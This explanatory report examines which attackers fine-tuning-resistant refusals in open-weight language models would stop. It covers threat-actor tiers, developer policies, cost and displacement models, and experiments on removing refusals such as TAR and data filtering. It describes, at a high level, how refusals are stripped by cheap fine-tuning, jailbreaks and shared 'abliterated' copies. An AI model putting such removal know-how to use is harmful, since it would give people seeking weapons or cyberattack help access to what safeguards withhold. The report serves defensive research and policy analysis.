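# Which malicious actors would be stopped by refusals that resist fine-tuning

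## Durable refusals and the attackers they are meant to stop

A refusal is a language model's trained habit of declining harmful requests, such as for help making a nerve agent or breaking into a hospital's network. Developers add this habit late in training, after the model has learned most of what it knows. Someone with a copy of the model can easily undo the habit by training the model a little further. A durable refusal is one that developers have trained to survive such retraining. Research on durable refusals is young, and people disagree about whom they would stop even if they worked. Possible attackers range from amateurs to organized criminals to government programs, and sceptics object that durable refusals would stop only people who posed little risk to begin with.

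### Open weights and fine-tuning

In practice, a language model is a large file of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, defines weights as the parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. Some companies keep the file private and let people use the model only through a service. The provider of such a hosted model can watch how customers use it, update its filters and close accounts. Other companies publish the file. Anyone can then download, change and run this open-weight model, and nobody can recall it. Download sites can remove their copies, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but a motivated person can still find the file elsewhere.

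The refusals of a hosted model are one layer of protection among several. An open-weight model loses the other layers because the attacker controls the computer it runs on. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a survey of the field, treats tampering and uncontrolled spread as the two defining difficulties.

Most tampering is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a chosen, usually small, set of examples. People fine-tune for ordinary reasons, such as adapting a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking. The same process can remove a model's refusals, and the people who make these stripped models often share them under the label "uncensored" or "abliterated". A jailbreak, by contrast, is a prompt that gets a model to answer what it would normally refuse, without changing its weights.

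Attackers can fine-tune hosted models too, since many providers sell fine-tuning as a service. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which is sceptical of restricting open weights, cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten hostile examples, for less than $0.20, compromised the safety training of a hosted OpenAI model. The paper concludes that limits on distribution do not address the real weakness, which is fine-tuning itself. That is an argument against restricting releases, but it is also a reason to want refusals that fine-tuning cannot remove.

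### What a durable refusal leaves in the model

Removing a model's refusal differs from teaching it an ability it never had. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, distinguishes training a model not to fulfil harmful requests from trying to remove the dangerous capability altogether. Shah and colleagues would prefer to remove the capability, but they say this has been technically elusive so far and worry that it would damage legitimate uses.

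A model with durable refusals has been trained not to help, but the hazardous knowledge stays in its weights. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found the same of current open-weight safeguards in general, which improve baseline safety without eliminating what the model learned in its main training. An attacker who gets past the refusal therefore recovers all of that knowledge at once, without needing expertise in biology or chemistry.

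*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested the alternative of filtering hazardous text out of the training data so that the model never learns it. An attacker then has to find, recognize and supply the missing material, which requires knowledge of weapons as well as AI.

A durable refusal protects only by raising the money, time and skill an attacker needs to get harmful help from the model despite the refusal. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) urges developers to invest in tamper-resistant safeguards, which it calls promising but early-stage. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that actors with the technical skill to fine-tune can often reverse protective modifications. This implies that the people stopped are those without that skill.

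### Three groups and three abilities

Whether a durable refusal stops an attacker depends on their ability to fine-tune a model, to train one from scratch, and to obtain another model that will do what they ask.

An opportunist has little technical skill or money and uses tools that others have made. He cannot fine-tune or train a model, so he depends on getting a compliant one from someone else. An organized criminal group seeks profit and has skilled members, a budget and paid services. It can fine-tune a model, or hire someone who can, but it cannot train a leading one, which according to Bengio and colleagues costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A state program is a government body, or a group working for one, with specialist staff and large computing resources. It can fine-tune, and the richest programs can train their own models, which another developer's refusals do not constrain.

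*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), from the American research organization RAND, uses a finer scale than these three groups, sorting attackers into five tiers of "operational capacity". *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions. The last column of the table below, added for this report, matches each tier to the nearest of the three groups.

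| Tier | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Nearest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur attempts | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Opportunist |
| Professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Between opportunist and criminal group |
| Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Organized criminal group |
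| Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | State program |
| Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State program |

The tiers are thresholds along a continuum, and each includes the capacities of those before it. RAND designed them for a different problem, the theft of weights from a company's servers, and the expertise they count is mostly in hacking and espionage. A team of ten experienced intruders may include nobody who has trained a model. The budgets are more relevant here. On these figures, only the top tier could pay for a leading model out of a single operation's funds, though a government can spend more on a national laboratory than on one operation.

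Zhang's taxonomy splits this single scale into parts. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, rates an attacker on six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the weapon or attack, organization, infrastructure, money and time. Technical sophistication, the attribute that matters most here, has five tiers:

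- **Basic:** writes prompts through existing interfaces.
- **Intermediate:** runs a model on equipment under his own control.
- **Advanced:** builds tools and automated workflows around models.
- **Expert:** changes the weights directly.
- **Pioneer:** does what the field had not thought possible.

Removing a refusal by fine-tuning thus takes Expert skill. Running a copy of the model whose refusals an expert has already removed takes Intermediate skill, and using such a copy through a service that somebody else runs takes only Basic skill.

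The Expert tier is very wide, covering both the twenty-cent experiment and the training of a frontier model from scratch. Zhang's separate scale for money distinguishes between them, putting a dedicated computing cluster for fine-tuning at $50,000 to $1 million, large-scale malicious fine-tuning at $1 million to $10 million, and frontier training above that. Durable refusals are meant to raise the cost of removal from the low end of the tier towards the high end. An increase from cents to a few thousand dollars would put removal beyond RAND's amateur, but would hardly affect a crime syndicate with $1 million to spend.

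### The attackers that developers name

A developer who wants refusals to resist fine-tuning has to decide which attackers they should stop. Zhang looked for such decisions in the safety policies that twelve frontier developers had published by April 21, 2026, collecting every description of an attacker who might use cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Eight of the twelve developers provided usable descriptions.

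| Developer | Mass-casualty weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A person who is not a subject expert | A moderately skilled person, for example with undergraduate-level understanding |
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, alone or in small teams; for novel weapons, expert-backed teams | None described |
| G42 | A person with introductory biology; "a determined actor" | "A determined actor" |
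| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Well-resourced state actors |
| Magic | A non-expert or an expert | An expert; a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing |
| Meta | Low-, moderate- and high-skilled actors, from small cells to well-resourced groups | None described; expert teams serve as a yardstick for speed |
| Microsoft | From a medium-skilled person with a science education to a PhD-level expert | From a low-skilled actor to a well-resourced expert |
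| OpenAI | Novices with a basic technical background, non-state actors, experts, terrorists | Lone actors, professional hackers |

Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker in either area, and xAI says almost nothing about one. Of the eight, only Magic specifies an attacker's education, time and money. The others use terms like "low-skilled" and "well-resourced", mostly without defining them, and Zhang reasonably asks what separates medium skill from low. Nobody can test whether a refusal holds against low-skilled attackers until someone specifies how many days and how much money such an attacker has.

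Google DeepMind reasons that the actors who would gain most help with mass-casualty weapons have low to medium resources, and that they are unlikely to be as capable of stealing a model's weights as the crime syndicates RAND describes. This is reassuring for a hosted model but not for an open-weight one, because those actors can download the weights without having to steal them.

Unfortunately, the survey has little from the developers who release weights. Meta and OpenAI have both published open-weight models and described attackers, but according to Zhang, other major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely not disclosed this kind of information. The survey covers only companies with published policies. DeepSeek or MiniMax may therefore have a careful internal account of likely attackers, but outsiders cannot check it.

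### Skill without intent, intent without skill

Both scales measure attackers' capabilities but not their motives. RAND's third tier includes both profit-seeking hacker groups and well-resourced terrorist organizations, and Zhang chose the six attributes as capacities for causing harm, with no row for motive. A lone attacker who hopes to kill thousands and a petty fraudster who wants better scam emails can therefore have the same profile: one person, a laptop, under $1,000, and no ability to change a model's weights. A durable refusal would obstruct them equally, but obstructing the first might prevent far more harm.

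Attackers' budgets are not closely related to their intent either. Zhang cites a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. Zhang also cites the sarin program of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which cost about $69 million in 2026 dollars.

Two hypothetical attackers in the same work illustrate this. One is a radicalized researcher with graduate training in microbiology, who works alone over several months with shared access to a university laboratory and less than $1,000. The other is a criminal group of five with rented infrastructure, between $50,000 and $1 million, and a planning horizon of days. Neither reaches the Expert tier, so neither could remove a refusal by fine-tuning without help. The group could pay someone to do it. The researcher would need a copy of the model whose refusals someone else had already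 removed, and might struggle even to run it. Zhang rates this person Intermediate but describes them as having little experience beyond consumer chatbots.

By this comparison, a durable refusal hinders the attacker who might kill many people more than it hinders attackers who want money. But Zhang also judges that a model would add little to the researcher's existing expertise and would help more with planning. How much the refusal protects people depends on this uplift, meaning how much more an attacker can achieve with a model than with other available means.

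### The objection and the reply

The sceptical case against durable refusals has three steps. Capable attackers can remove the refusals or train their own model. Incapable attackers could not do much damage even with a model's help. Anyone in between will switch to another route (displacement), such as a copy with the refusals already removed, a jailbreak or a model with weaker refusals. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) gives the best support for the third step, noting that low-resource users do not have to modify a model themselves because a professional team can strip its refusals and re-release it for ordinary people to download.

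If opportunists depend on a small number of skilled people for models with the refusals removed, then refusals strong enough to defeat those suppliers would also cut off the opportunists, including those who would never have tried to remove the refusals themselves. The refusals would not have to defeat a state, unless the state chose to publish its copy. They would have to defeat every supplier, though, because one who succeeded could supply everyone else.

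Bengio and colleagues write that many users will lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards from open-weight models, but that highly motivated malicious actors are a concern. The sceptics are right that stopping people without the incentive achieves nothing, since they were never a threat. A durable refusal could make a difference only for people who have the incentive but lack the skill. The second step of the sceptical case assumes that such people are either very rare or harmless even with help. Whether that is true depends on how many of them there are, what a model would add to their efforts, and how easily they could find another model.

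Tests of the refusals do not settle which attackers they would stop either. Shah and colleagues note that a developer's own testers can measure how hard a dangerous capability is to reach by trying to break the developer's safeguards, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. Bengio and colleagues likewise list how well technical defences against the misuse of open-weight models work in the real world as a key gap in the evidence.

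## Theory: when a harder route stops an attacker

A blocked attacker can switch to another route, so a durable refusal stops him only when every route to adequate help takes more effort or money than he is willing to spend. Most disagreement about durable refusals is about how often that happens.

### Seven routes to harmful help

Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model with durable refusals. An attacker who wants help that the model refuses to give has at least seven ways to seek it, and the refusals affect some of these routes much more than others.

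| Route | What it costs the attacker | Effect of durable refusals in this one model |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak the model | Time spent on prompts, or the price of a prompt that someone else found | None intended, since the training is aimed at changes to the weights |
| Fine-tune it | Computing, examples and skill | Higher cost, which is the purpose |
| Edit its weights directly, without further training | Mostly skill | Higher cost, if the developer also trained against such edits |
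| Download a copy that someone else stripped | A search, and hardware to run the copy | None once a copy exists, but the refusals may prevent or delay it |
| Rent a service that runs a compliant model | A fee, and trust in the seller | Higher cost for a seller who relies on this model |
| Use another model with weaker refusals | A search, and perhaps worse help | None |
| Train a model | Computing, data and specialist staff | None |

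Money is only part of what makes a route harder. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) say attackers adopt an AI tool because it cuts their costs, lets them attack more victims at once, is easy to use, or helps them get past defences. They expect opportunists in particular to favour tools that need little expertise. An opportunist cannot fine-tune a model himself, so that route costs him whatever a skilled person would charge to do it.

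### The cheapest route sets the price

Attack trees are a standard way for security engineers to reason about such choices. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, puts the attacker's goal at the top of the tree and the ways of reaching it on the branches below. The goal costs as much as the cheapest branch if any one branch is enough, or the sum of all the branches if the attacker needs every one.

The seven routes are alternatives, so the cost of harmful help to a given attacker is

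C = min(c₁, c₂, …, c₇)

where each c is what one route would cost him, counting only routes that give adequate help. If W is the most he will pay, he gives up only when C is greater than W.

In an invented example, fine-tuning costs an attacker $200, a jailbreak would cost him $300 in time, and every other route costs more than $1,000, so he fine-tunes. If the developer raises the cost of fine-tuning to $20,000, the attacker switches to the jailbreak. The $19,800 increase in the cost of fine-tuning raises the attacker's own cost by only $100. If the jailbreak had cost $150 from the start, he would never have fine-tuned, and the developer's work would have made no difference.

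In Schneier's example, the cheapest way to open a safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person enough to raise the necessary bribe to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because for that amount the attacker can hire thugs to threaten the person instead.

The minimum is a simplification because it treats help as either adequate or useless. An attacker who falls back on a weaker model still gets some help, but may do less harm with it. A durable refusal can therefore reduce harm without stopping anyone, if the next route gives worse help as well as being harder.

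Schneier's rule for steps that the attacker needs together also applies, because harmful help is one step in an attack that may also require materials, equipment, stolen passwords or a place to work. An extra $20,000 could end a project whose other costs come to $5,000, but it would hardly affect one that costs $2 million. Withholding the model's help achieves little if something else was holding the attacker back.

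Phishing may be such a case. Lukošiūtė and Swanda looked for a surge in phishing after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in 2023. An industry group's count fell suddenly that spring, which the group attributed to the closure of Freenom, a program that gave away domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that the work of writing emails probably had not been limiting the number of attacks. They concede that slow adoption would also fit these early figures.

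### How long an attacker will keep trying

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer might estimate W, which is harder than defining it. The paper presents a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting, for a hypothetical hosted model that could help with some large-scale harm.

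Their attacker is a novice, a lone person with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000. That is a much richer amateur than RAND's. A misuse attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. Three curves then describe what happens:

- The willingness-to-pay distribution gives the amount of time that novices will put into an attempt. One gives up after three weeks and another after a year.
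- The time-cost curve gives the chance of success after a given amount of time. A helpful model raises the curve.
- The evasion-cost curve relates the time a person spends getting around the safeguards to the number of harmful requests he gets answered. The developer estimates it by paying skilled testers to attack the safeguards.

The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) is the distribution of time that novices invest, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The developer calculates R once for a world without the model and once for a world with the protected model. The difference is the model's uplift, expressed as expected harm. (The formula printed for the world without the model contains the unprotected model's curve, apparently by mistake, since the text defines a separate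 curve for that case.)

Safeguards enter by delaying the novice. If he would make Q requests a day to an unprotected model, then r requests take him r/Q days. If getting those requests past the safeguards takes E(r) further days, then

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Suppose a novice makes five requests a day and needs 50 answers. Without safeguards, this takes ten days. If evading the safeguards takes another 20 days, his chance of success on day 30 is what it would have been on day ten. A novice who would have quit on day 25 never reaches that chance, while one prepared to spend a year loses very little.

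The same reasoning applies to open-weight models, but the numbers look much worse for the defender. The provider of a hosted model bans accounts, retrains against newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours and can shut off access, so the attacker has to keep putting in effort. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden release of a jailbreak that worked on every request. With their example settings, risk took three months to cross the developer's limit, longer than the one month the developer had allowed itself to respond.

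An attacker who holds the weights has to remove the refusals only once, so E(r) in the formula becomes a fixed delay, the same for five requests as for 5,000. For someone who downloads a copy with the refusals already removed, the delay is only the time the download takes, and the developer cannot patch that copy. The safety case also relies on the safeguards staying in place, on the grounds that nobody outside the developer seems likely to be both willing and able to remove them. For an open-weight model, whether anyone is able to remove them is the point in dispute.

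Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, which probably understates the effect of safeguards, because some people may never start if they hear that the AI model will not help. It also assumes that the AI model affects risk only through the time an attempt takes, which leaves out attackers who give up for lack of money or skill.

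### The choice of baseline

Without the model, attackers could still use search engines, textbooks and other models. The more the developer counts as already available, the less harm it attributes to the new model in the safety case.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the additional risk that open models create beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search, and sets out six steps for assessing it. An analyst describes, in order, the threat, including the attackers and their resources; the risk that exists without open models; existing defences; the evidence of additional risk; the ease of defending against that risk; and the assumptions and uncertainties in the analysis. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They add that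 the incomplete studies are not necessarily wrong, but are insufficient on their own to show that open models had increased the risk.

In one of their two worked cases, automated searches for software vulnerabilities, they judged the marginal risk low because attackers had long used other tools for this. That judgement applied to the models of early 2024 and would need fresh evidence today. In the other case, sexual images of real people made without consent, they judged it considerable because a specially tuned model lets non-experts do what used to take skill with image-editing software. They also warn that robust safeguards in future models would not prevent misuse of models already released.

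By the same reasoning, a durable refusal can keep from attackers only what the protected model can do beyond the best unprotected alternative. If an equally capable model with ordinary refusals is available, the durable refusal adds no protection. If the protected model is a year ahead in some dangerous skill, the refusal keeps that year's progress from attackers, but this protection shrinks as unprotected models catch up.

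Each release can also raise the baseline for judging the next, which suits developers. Transformer, an online publication about AI, reports in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss to perform malicious tasks before releasing it, and concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than others already available. Transformer objects that a series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, can add up to a large increase in danger. Similarly, each developer can truthfully say that its own durable refusals would achieve little while others release models without them, although such refusals might achieve a good deal if every leading developer adopted them.

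### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the argument. An open-weight model could help people cause harm, and 1,000 opportunists would each pay up to $500 for that help, while 50 organized criminal groups would each pay up to $50,000. Removing ordinary refusals costs $200, so all of them can afford it. Durable refusals raise the cost to $20,000.

If no other route exists, the durable refusals stop all 1,000 opportunists, who make up 95% of the attackers, and none of the groups. How much harm this averts depends on what each kind of attacker would have done with the model. Suppose the model would add one unit of harm through all the opportunists together and 25 units through the groups. Durable refusals then avert at most 1/26 of the added harm, or about 4%. If the opportunists' harm is a hundred times larger, because a few of them want to kill many people and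 the model would make that possible, the limit rises to 100/125, or 80%.

In this example, the refusals would stop the same people whether removal cost $600 or $20,000, and they would stop nobody else until the cost passed $50,000. Real attackers' budgets vary more than this, but a higher cost still helps only if it rises past the limits of people who would have done harm.

Nobody knows the ratio of harm. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how AI changes the harm from cyberattacks. They modelled nine types of attack, breaking each into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage done. Current AI increased the estimated harm in seven of the nine. They did not find that AI consistently helped weaker attackers more than stronger ones, or the reverse. They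 advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The cybersecurity experts they consulted disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chances of success. So there is no good evidence for either 4% or 80% as a figure for cybercrime, and the study does not cover mass-casualty weapons.

### One publisher is enough

The example so far leaves out the possibility that a group strips the model and then shares the result. Suppose each of the 50 groups has a 2% chance of publishing its copy, independently of the others. The chance that at least one copy appears is

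1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

Once a copy is public, the opportunists no longer have to pay $20,000, and the durable refusals stop nobody. The expected benefit falls accordingly.

| Added harm, opportunists to groups | Most that durable refusals avert if nobody publishes | Average after allowing for publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 25 | 4% | 1.4% |
| 100 to 25 | 80% | 29% |

To keep the chance of a public copy below 10%, each group's chance of publishing would have to be about 0.2%. If the 2% is a yearly chance, the first copy appears after about a year on average, and the chance that one exists after three years is 95%. Durable refusals may be better understood as a way to delay a public copy, which is valuable if people use the time to strengthen other defences.

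The assumption of independence is too pessimistic in one respect. If the refusals are hard to remove, the same obstacle may stop most of the groups at once, which lowers the chance that any of them publishes. Criminals also have a reason to keep a stripped model private. A group that spent $20,000 could charge 1,000 opportunists $100 each and take in $100,000, but only while nobody gives the model away. Since $100 is well within the opportunists' budget, a rented service can undo the protection even if no copy becomes public.

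The more important suppliers may be people with no criminal purpose. Transformer reports hundreds of abliterated versions of gpt-oss since its release, and Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counts about 7,000 openly shared models tuned to lack safeguards. Many of the people who make such models may be hobbyists. They can strip ordinary refusals cheaply, but few would spend $20,000 on a model they planned to give away. Durable refusals have their best chance of working against these suppliers, because a price that would not deter a criminal might deter a volunteer. But a single wealthy enthusiast, or a research team that wants to show the refusals can be broken, could still remove them and share the model.

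Some attackers may be unable to use a model even after a copy without refusals is public. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a lack of expertise or the cost of computing can keep people from using a model whose weights are freely available. An opportunist with an ordinary laptop cannot run the largest models, with or without their refusals, though he could pay someone to run one for him.

### The training-cost ceiling

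Even a perfect method of making refusals durable has a limit, because an attacker who can train an equivalent model will not spend more than that on removing the refusals from someone else's. An early paper, *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), takes this limit as its target and aims to make a model so costly to adapt to harmful tasks that an adversary would rather start from scratch.

The ceiling for a leading model is far beyond the budget of any criminal group in the example, but it is much lower for older and smaller models. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that the computing for Meta's Llama 2 models would cost about $6 million at February 2024 rental prices. That excludes staff and data, so repeating the work would cost more.

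The cost of training a model is a ceiling only for attackers who are able to train one. A group with money but no specialists might pay more to remove a model's refusals than a competent laboratory would pay to train the model. For most attackers, though, the practical limit is probably well below the cost of training, because they rarely need a complete equivalent of the model. They might get what they want by adapting a smaller model or supplementing an unprotected one with material on a single subject. Refusals also leave the knowledge in the weights, so removing them should take much less work than teaching a model that knowledge from scratch.

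Costs also fall over time. The research group Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about threefold each year, and that hardware delivers about 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year. Together, these cut the cost about 4.2-fold each year, or about 74-fold over three years. A developer who wants removing the refusals to still cost more than $10,000 in three years would therefore have to make it cost more than about $740,000 today.

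| Removal stays above $10,000 for | Cost needed today if only hardware improves (1.4-fold a year) | Cost needed today at a 4.2-fold yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $14,000 | $42,000 |
| 3 years | $27,000 | $740,000 |
| 5 years | $54,000 | $13 million |

The last figure is more than twice the computing bill for Llama 2. On the faster trend, no safeguard could keep the cost of getting a model of that kind without refusals above $10,000 for five years, because attackers could train their own for less. In the worked example, the $20,000 cost of removing the refusals would fall below the opportunists' $500 limit after about two and a half years on the faster trend and after eleven on the slower one.

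So the result depends heavily on which trend applies, and the faster one may not apply to removal. Epoch's threefold gain measures how much less it costs to train a new model to a given standard. An attacker removing refusals from a particular model is working on a file that never changes. Better training algorithms don't necessarily make that easier, though cheaper hardware does. Costs could also depart from the trend in either direction. Chip prices may stop falling at the old rate, or a new attack could cut the cost of removal a hundredfold in a week. Separately from the price of computing, coding agents that do the engineering would reduce the skill an attacker needs.

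The decay is less worrying because durable refusals need to last only while the model is ahead of unprotected ones. Three years after its release, unprotected models may well offer the same help, and its refusals then protect very little even if they hold. This is not very reassuring when the dangerous knowledge does not go out of date, as with instructions for a weapon, because society then needs better defences before any of these models becomes easy to misuse.

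### Whether blocked attackers switch

The cost model assumes that a blocked attacker moves smoothly to the next-cheapest route. Criminologists call this displacement and have studied whether real offenders do it. *Defining Displacement*, part of a guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, distinguishes changes of time, place, target, method and type of crime. Moving from one AI model to another would be a change of method.

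Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder, such as better locks or identity checks. They concluded that displacement was the exception and usually cancelled only part of the gain when it happened. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, the evaluators checked for displacement more than 570 times and found signs of it in 26% of those checks. In 27% they found the opposite, a fall in crime beyond the area or targets that the measure covered. Of the 49 checks for changes of method, 11 (22%) found displacement.

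These percentages measure how often evaluators saw any sign of switching, not the share of blocked offenders who switched methods, so the 22% should not be read that way. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* warns that many of the studies had designs too weak for confident conclusions, and that most could not compare displacement with the gains. Offenders may also have switched to crimes that nobody recorded. *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011), a later review of focused policing, also concludes that displacement is far from inevitable, but it covers crime moving between neighbourhoods, which is a poor guide to how someone chooses between models.

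According to the Center's guide, some offenders don't switch when a crime gets harder because they prefer places and methods they know, and learning new ones takes effort. Opportunists are more likely than career criminals to give up rather than switch. When Sweden tightened identity checks on cheques, fraud fell sharply, and researchers who looked at likely alternative crimes found no sign that offenders had moved to them. The fall in phishing after Freenom closed may be similar, since scammers could still have bought domain names elsewhere.

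This evidence suggests that even a modest obstacle might stop an opportunist with a passing interest in crime. But switching models takes far less effort than switching crimes, because it requires no travel or new skills. Someone determined to commit mass murder is also unlikely to give up as easily as a casual cheque fraudster. The criminological record therefore probably understates how often the attackers who matter most would switch models, although nobody seems to have measured this.

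In the worked example, the 29% falls to about 15% if half of the blocked opportunists switch to another adequate model, and to zero if they all do.

The effect of durable refusals also depends on where attackers go instead. If an opportunist abandons a downloadable model and tries to jailbreak a hosted one, the provider can monitor his requests, close his account and report him to the police. Criminologists would call this benign displacement, because the new behaviour does less harm than the old. If he moves to a criminal service built on a more capable model, the durable refusals may have increased the harm.

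## Experiments on the cost of removing refusals

Researchers estimate the effort needed to remove refusals by fine-tuning a model on harmful examples, as an attacker would, and recording how much training it takes before the model complies. Most count steps, each of which is one update to the model's weights after it processes a small batch of examples. Others count the examples, or the tokens (word fragments) in them. These units are easy to confuse, but one step may cover four examples or a hundred.

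### Ordinary refusals

Ordinary refusals barely slow down an attacker who can fine-tune. In an experiment that cost twenty cents, fine-tuning on ten hostile examples was enough to undo the refusals of a hosted OpenAI model. *SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which fine-tuning on 100 harmful questions with answers undid the safety training of several models.

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) measured how much refusal was left after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's open-weight model with eight billion parameters, in five ways and then tried to jailbreak it. On average, 72.5% of the attempts succeeded, so the model still withheld a harmful answer a little over a quarter of the time.

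Jain and colleagues, in a 2023 paper quoted in *Deep Ignorance*, describe fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain intact, which could explain why refusals are so easy to remove. They found that a little further fine-tuning revives the hidden abilities.

### TAR: training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues designed a defence called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. The developer starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and then repeats this cycle:

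1. Fine-tune a copy of the model as an attacker would, for 64 steps.
2. Measure how unsafe the attacked copy has become.
3. Adjust the original model so that the same attack would do less damage, while preserving its ordinary abilities.

In symbols, the developer looks for the weights θ that minimize

λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over many such attacks. The penalty L_TR is low when the attacked model is still safe on the hazardous data D_TR. The penalty L_retain is low when the unattacked model still performs well on the harmless data D_retain. L_retain adds the model's prediction error on harmless text to a measure of how far its internal activity has drifted from that of the starting model. The two λ values set the balance between safety and usefulness. Unlike ordinary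 safety training, which penalizes a model's current behavior, TAR penalizes how the model would behave after an attack.

The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. The earlier method in *Self-Destructing Models* aimed to maximize the attacker's training error. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to raise the error sharply for the first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. For hazardous knowledge, they instead rewarded the attacked model for being maximally uncertain about the next word, and this impeded the simulated attacker for the whole run. For refusals, they rewarded the attacked model for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

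They tested the knowledge version on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, which lasted 500 steps by default. They used multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous expertise. Each question had four options, so guessing scores 25%.

| Subject | Undefended model | TAR before attack | TAR after attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
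| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

An older method for suppressing knowledge looked as good as TAR in biosecurity before an attack, when the model scored 31.2%, but the score rose to 64.9% afterwards. TAR did much better after an attack, although it lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by about 10.6 percentage points and held up less well against some cheaper forms of fine-tuning.

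TAR was far less effective at protecting refusals than at suppressing knowledge. After fine-tuning, 63.9% of jailbreak attempts succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model (63.9% is from the paper's table; its text gives 61.7%). TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3. Tamirisa and colleagues used only 100 rounds of this training for refusals, compared with 750 for knowledge, so a longer run might have done better. As it stands, an attacker who was refused could probably get an answer by rewording the request a few times.

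### Filtering the training data

The longest resistance to fine-tuning so far comes from filtering the training data, a method that does not involve refusals. *Deep Ignorance* trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, after removing documents related to biological threats. The strictest version dropped every document flagged by a keyword list, about 8% to 9% of the total. In a milder version, a small classifier picked out some of the harmless flagged documents to keep in the last phase of training. The filtering took less than 1% as much computation as the training.

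The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times as long as comparison models whose safeguards were added after training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models.

A filtered model lacks knowledge rather than declining requests, so this is not evidence for durable refusals. Developers also can't use filtering to make refusals last. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, filtering seems to produce durable safeguards when it removes a whole scientific domain, but not when it targets a simple tendency such as toxicity or a willingness to answer harmful requests.

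Models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt. Some safeguards added after training helped against this, but none of the defences tested stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information in the prompt.

### What outside testers found

Developers of defences usually report better results than outside testers do. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that papers on defences often claim resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but outside testers have not confirmed resistance beyond several hundred steps for any method. The methods that last longest also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

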